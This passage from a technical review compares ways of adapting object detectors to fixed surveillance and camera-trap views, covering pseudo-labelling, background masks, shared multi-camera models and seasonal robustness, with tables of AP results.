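Zhang and Hoai built a method for fixed cameras. It first runs the two Faster R-CNN base detectors on 27,000 training frames from each camera and keeps boxes that score above 0.5. Boxes above 0.9 also start a tracker, which follows the object for up to two seconds forwards and backwards in time. Tracking backwards helps when someone walks towards the camera, because the tracker starts from a large, detailed view and follows the person back to frames where they appear smaller.

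This produces many boxes around the same object, so the program links boxes of the same category whose IoU exceeds 0.85. It then keeps the box with the most links in each group. For example, if box B is linked to both A and C, but A and C aren't linked to each other, the program keeps B.

Merging removes duplicates but, as Zhang and Hoai note, not false positives. A box without links forms its own group and stays, so a post that only one detector labels as a person still gets a pseudo-label. The second detector can add objects the first missed, but it can't remove the first one's false positives.

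The next step makes the training images more varied. The program sometimes copies half of the boxes from one frame into the same positions in another. A car copied from a parking space at 10:05 lands in the same space at 10:20, so its size and the asphalt around it still fit, whereas a random position could put it on a wall.

### A picture of the empty street

The method also estimates what the scene looks like without objects. For each pixel, the program averages the values from all frames in which no pseudo-label covers that pixel:

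B = Σ(I × M) / ΣM

Here I is the pixel's value in a frame, and M is 0 if a box covers the pixel and 1 otherwise. Suppose a pixel on the road has the values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 in three frames, and a detected white van covers it in the third. Its background value is then (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2.

The program then compares each frame with the background to compute an object mask:

(I − B + 1) × 0.5

For the van, this gives (0.8 − 0.2 + 1) × 0.5 = 0.8. Wherever the frame matches the background, the result is 0.5, so the van stands out from a uniform grey. The detector receives this mask along with the ordinary image. The program updates the background every 90 seconds to follow changes in the light.

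If a box covers a pixel in every frame, the program has no image of the background there and fills the gap from the surrounding pixels. This suggests a problem with false positives that never move, though Zhang and Hoai didn't test it separately. If the detector labels a light post as a person in every frame, the program may remove the post from the background, and the mask will then show the post as clearly as it shows the van.

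The opposite problem occurs when the detector always misses a parked car. No box covers the car, so it becomes part of the background, and the mask shows 0.5 where it stands. In both cases the mask confirms the original error.

### What each part contributes

The full method raised the ResNet-101 detector's AP by 3.76 points and its AP50 by 4.45. That is more than a third of the ten-point gap between COCO and Scenes100. Zhang and Hoai also measured the gain with parts of the method removed.

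| Parts used | AP gain | AP50 gain |
|---|---|---|
| One detector's boxes, with tracking | 0.58 | −0.30 |
| Two detectors, no tracking | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Two detectors, with tracking | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus pasting at random positions | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| The same, but pasting at original positions | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| Two detectors, tracking and object mask | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Full method | 3.76 | 4.45 |

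Pseudo-labels alone gained less than one point, and adding the mask accounted for most of the remaining gain. The image and the mask each pass through the backbone, and the network averages their features, which slowed the detector from 17.8 to 11.9 images per second on a powerful graphics card. Another version combined the two inputs at the start and barely slowed the detector, but without pasting it gained only 1.85 points.

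A stricter threshold for pseudo-labels did not reliably help. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the AP gain from 0.95 to 1.47 points, but at 0.9 the gain fell to 0.33, and AP50 was 3.02 points below the unadapted detector's. A high threshold excludes some false positives, but it also leaves more real objects unlabelled, so the detector learns to treat them as background.

Methods designed for other kinds of domain shift did worse on these cameras. RoyChowdhury and colleagues' approach raised AP by 0.80 points, and LODS raised it by 0.45. Four others lowered AP: TIA by 0.32 points, Adaptive Teacher by 0.75, STAC by 1.26 and H2FA by 3.10. TIA and H2FA are meant to make source and target features similar, an approach Zhang and Hoai consider hard to train and sensitive to settings. Zhang and Hoai mostly kept the settings published for other datasets, so careful tuning might improve these results.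 H2FA is also designed to use human labels of which objects each image contains, but in this test it was given pseudo-labels.

Adaptation raised the average score, but its effect varied widely between cameras. At camera 154, weighted AP rose from 17.59 to 27.19. At the snowy camera 093, it fell from 54.91 to 50.08, because the pseudo-labels contained false positives and the adapted detector learned them. This is the clearest direct evidence that self-training can reinforce a detector's mistakes. Adaptation also lowered the score at camera 051, probably because the pseudo-labels didn't separate parked cars that partly hid one another.

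### Newer detectors and better labels

Justad tested adaptation on the same RF-DETR and YOLO11 models. Every model trained on 9,000 frames per camera, covering 30 minutes, with its backbone fixed so that it would keep what it had learned before. The pseudo-labels came from four sources:

- **Unrefined:** the detector's own boxes with a score of at least 0.5.
- **Tiles and tracking:** the detector's own boxes from whole frames and enlarged tiles, plus low-scoring boxes recovered by tracking in both directions.
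- **Two large detectors:** boxes from RF-DETR Large and the largest YOLO11, with Zhang and Hoai's tracking and merging.
- **SAM 3:** boxes from a large model that finds and follows whatever a user describes in words.

The table shows the change in weighted AP after ordinary training, without an object mask.

| Detector | Unrefined | Tiles and tracking | Two large detectors | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
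| RF-DETR Medium | −1.3 | +2.4 | +0.1 | +2.3 |
| RF-DETR Nano | −3.9 | +2.6 | +3.4 | +5.4 |
| YOLO11 Large | −11.7 | +2.2 | −0.8 | +4.9 |
| YOLO11 Nano | −7.4 | +5.7 | +10.4 | +13.5 |

Training on unrefined labels harmed all four detectors on average. YOLO11 Large's average recall fell from 49.3 to 32.0 per cent, and its AP for small objects fell from 13.8 to 6.2. This fits the calculation above, in which objects below the threshold are treated as background. But Justad also reset the detectors' final layers before training, so relearning these layers from poor labels may account for some of the loss. RF-DETR Medium lost much less after the same reset.

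Tiles and tracking turned the loss into a gain for every detector, even though each detector still produced its own labels. The tracker starts from boxes that score above 0.5, then looks in other frames for matching boxes with scores as low as 0.01. It can recover a car that briefly drives through shade, but not one that scores below 0.5 in every frame and tile.

Adding Zhang and Hoai's object mask helped RF-DETR further. With labels from tiles and tracking, it increased RF-DETR Medium's gain from 2.4 to 3.8 points. This improvement came entirely from detecting people, for whom AP rose from 31.0 to 37.4, while AP for vehicles fell slightly from 51.5 to 50.5. The mask did not help YOLO11 consistently, and it made the Large model slightly worse with most kinds of label.

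### Can a small adapted detector replace a large one?

The next table compares weighted AP before adaptation with the best results from the detector's own refined labels and from any source.

| Detector | Unadapted | Best with own labels | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR Medium | 45.4 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| RF-DETR Nano | 41.1 | 44.7 | 47.6 |
| YOLO11 Large | 42.3 | 44.4 | 47.2 |
| YOLO11 Nano | 24.1 | 30.3 | 37.5 |

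RF-DETR Nano scored two points higher than the unadapted RF-DETR Medium when adapted with SAM 3's labels, and slightly lower than it when adapted with its own. YOLO11 Nano's score rose by more than half but remained below the unadapted YOLO11 Large's on average. At one camera, scene 058, YOLO11 Nano scored 51.2 to YOLO11 Large's 52.0, with about a tenth as many parameters.

RF-DETR Nano's success saves less computing power than its name suggests, because the model has 30.5 million parameters, compared with 33.7 million for the Medium version. Nano's usual speed advantage probably comes partly from a smaller input image, but Justad ran both models at 640 by 640 pixels. Justad relied on published speeds instead of measuring them, so the thesis doesn't show how much computing power the adapted Nano would save.

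A small detector trained on SAM 3's labels learns from a larger model, so this is also not strictly self-training. Someone needs to run SAM 3 on footage from every camera at least once, after which the small detector can run alone.

### What happens in winter

A detector that fits one scene closely may do worse when the scene changes. To test this, Justad took detectors trained on summer footage from camera 001 and ran them on the generated winter frames described earlier. The table shows how the weighted AP of models trained on SAM 3's labels differs from that of the unadapted detector in the same season.

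| Detector | Summer | Winter | Summer, with mask | Winter, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR Medium | +6.2% | +1.9% | +12.7% | −1.4% |
| RF-DETR Nano | +17.5% | +14.1% | +22.6% | +8.2% |
| YOLO11 Large | +12.1% | −1.1% | +13.5% | −5.2% |
| YOLO11 Nano | +37.0% | +2.4% | +37.5% | +0.9% |

Whenever adaptation helped in summer, the advantage shrank or disappeared in winter. It shrank more with the object mask, possibly because the background image was outdated. If asphalt had a value of 0.3 in summer and snow has a value of 0.9, the mask gives the empty, snow-covered road a value of (0.9 − 0.3 + 1) × 0.5 = 0.8, as if a white van covered it. A background image from the current day would avoid this, but the detector would still have learned what cars and people look like against a summer street.

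These figures come from one camera, artificial snow and one training run per configuration, so another run might change the ranking of the models. Justad used a single random seed for the whole study, but the averages over 100 cameras are less affected by chance than the winter results.

Real seasonal change remains largely untested. In Scenes100, the test frames come from later in the same recording as the training frames, so the gains apply to the next hour or so rather than the next six months. An operator could adapt the detector again every few weeks, but if each round starts from the previous round's labels, errors such as the post could become more entrenched. Starting each round from the original detector would limit this.

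### One model for many cameras

Separate adaptation also creates a practical problem for anyone with many cameras. A server for 100 cameras needs 100 copies of the detector, which at 230 megabytes each take up 23 gigabytes. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reduced this by copying only some of the layers near the input and the output. All cameras share the rest. If these layers make up a share α of the network and there are B copies of them, the size of the whole model is

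(1 + α(B − 1)) × original size

The published sizes imply an α of about 0.014, so ten copies increase the size by only 13 per cent, to 259 megabytes. A program groups cameras with similar images and assigns each group to one copy. Each frame passes through only one copy, so the detector runs at nearly its original speed.

The pseudo-labels are simpler than before. The original detector produces them from frames enlarged to twice their width and height, which helps it find small objects, and the new model learns to find the same objects at normal size. With ten copies, the ResNet-101 detector's weighted AP rose from 42.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.7 for Zhang and Hoai's 2023 method.

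Zhang and colleagues also trained a single detector on footage from all 100 cameras, without copying any layers, and 100 separate detectors. The table gives weighted AP, calculated from the published differences.

| Detector | Unadapted | One shared | 100 separate | Ten copies of some layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 42.0 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-18 | 35.7 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
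| YOLOv8s | 44.1 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| DINO-5scale | 40.5 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 |

Most of the gain came from training one shared detector on all the cameras together. For ResNet-101, this added 7.7 points, and the ten copies added only 0.6 more. The detectors seem to have learned mainly what these cameras have in common, such as small objects, rather than the details of one street. These results don't show how well the shared detector would work on a new camera, because it was trained on footage from every camera in the test.

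The benefit of sharing a model across cameras depends on the method. When Zhang and Hoai trained one model for all cameras with their 2023 method, the AP gain fell from 3.76 to 2.77 points.

Adaptation also changed which detector was best. YOLOv8s fell from first to third, while DINO-5scale rose from third to first. Zhang and colleagues expected YOLOv8s to gain less from enlarged frames because it was already better at finding small objects. Anyone planning to adapt a detector should therefore compare the candidates after adaptation.

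### Learning from empty frames

Some cameras record almost nothing but background. A wildlife camera may run for weeks before a bobcat appears, and a car park may stay empty all night. Self-training is especially risky on such footage because any pseudo-label on an empty frame is a false positive.

In *Instance-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much empty frames can help a detector adapt. They trained a Faster R-CNN on 2,872 labelled daytime camera-trap pictures of animals and 2,678 infrared pictures without animals, then tested it on 534 infrared pictures with animals. They also simulated streets by day and by night.

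| Method | AP50, infrared animals | AP50, simulated night street |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| Adaptive Teacher (self-training) | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| CAT (self-training) | 22.0 | 38.0 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 49.4 | 54.8 |

Both self-training methods did worse than no adaptation, as expected when all the pseudo-labels are wrong. Yu and colleagues' method, which uses no pseudo-labels, averages the network's features over background regions and over each kind of labelled animal, giving one point in feature space for each. Training moves the day and night background points closer together while keeping the directions from background to animals the same.

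As a two-dimensional example, suppose the average for deer is (1, 1), the daytime background is (0, 0) and the infrared background is (1, 0). The direction to the deer is (0.71, 0.71) from the daytime background and (0, 1) from the infrared background. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between these directions, 0.71 + 0.29 = 1, and falls to 0 when they match. Another loss keeps the features of different animals apart, so that the network can't satisfy the first two conditions by making all its features alike.

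On the simulated street, aligning the backgrounds alone gained 4.2 points, and all three parts together gained 10.1. Useful training for a new camera could therefore begin before anyone walks past. But the camera-trap test measured a change from visible light to infrared across many pictures, not adaptation to a single view. All of its test pictures also contained animals, so it didn't measure whether the detector produces fewer false positives on empty frames.

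### Adding a few human labels

A few human labels could correct the errors that pseudo-labels repeat, but none of these adaptation experiments measured how much, say, 20 hand-labelled frames per camera would add. The closest comparison is He and colleagues' cyclist detector, which did almost as well with GPS-derived boxes as with human labels. However, the GPS gave independent information about where the cyclist was, which a detector's own boxes do not provide.

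With a fixed camera, one correction can apply to thousands of frames. If someone marks a post that the detector mistakes for a person, a program can delete the false person box from all 27,000 training frames. If someone draws a box around a parked car that the detector misses, the program can copy the box into every frame until the car leaves. Nobody appears to have tested this on Scenes100, but it addresses the two errors that self-training is most likely to reinforce. The frames used for these corrections should stay out of the test set, or the result will look better than it is.

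### Adapting the detector or replacing it

A stronger general detector is often the simplest remedy. Replacing YOLO11 Nano with an unadapted RF-DETR Nano raises weighted AP from 24.1 to 41.1, more than the best adaptation achieved for YOLO11 Nano. The published times per image are similar, at 2.2 and 2.3 milliseconds, but Justad's larger input probably makes RF-DETR Nano slower than its published figure. RF-DETR Nano also has about twelve times as many parameters, so adapting the smaller detector may be the only option on a camera with very little memory.

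Among stronger detectors, the choice between using a larger model and adapting a smaller one is closer. Moving from RF-DETR Nano to Medium without adaptation gains 4.2 points, while adapting Nano gains 3.6 points with its own labels and 6.5 with labels from SAM 3.

A general detector also has no scene-specific advantage to lose when the season changes. On the generated winter frames, the unadapted RF-DETR Medium scored 66.0, slightly more than the best adapted RF-DETR Nano at 65.6. An operator whose hardware can run the larger model could therefore start with it unadapted, test it on labelled frames from the camera, and adapt it only if the remaining errors justify the work. Adaptation still helped RF-DETR Medium, raising its average score from 45.4 to 49.1.
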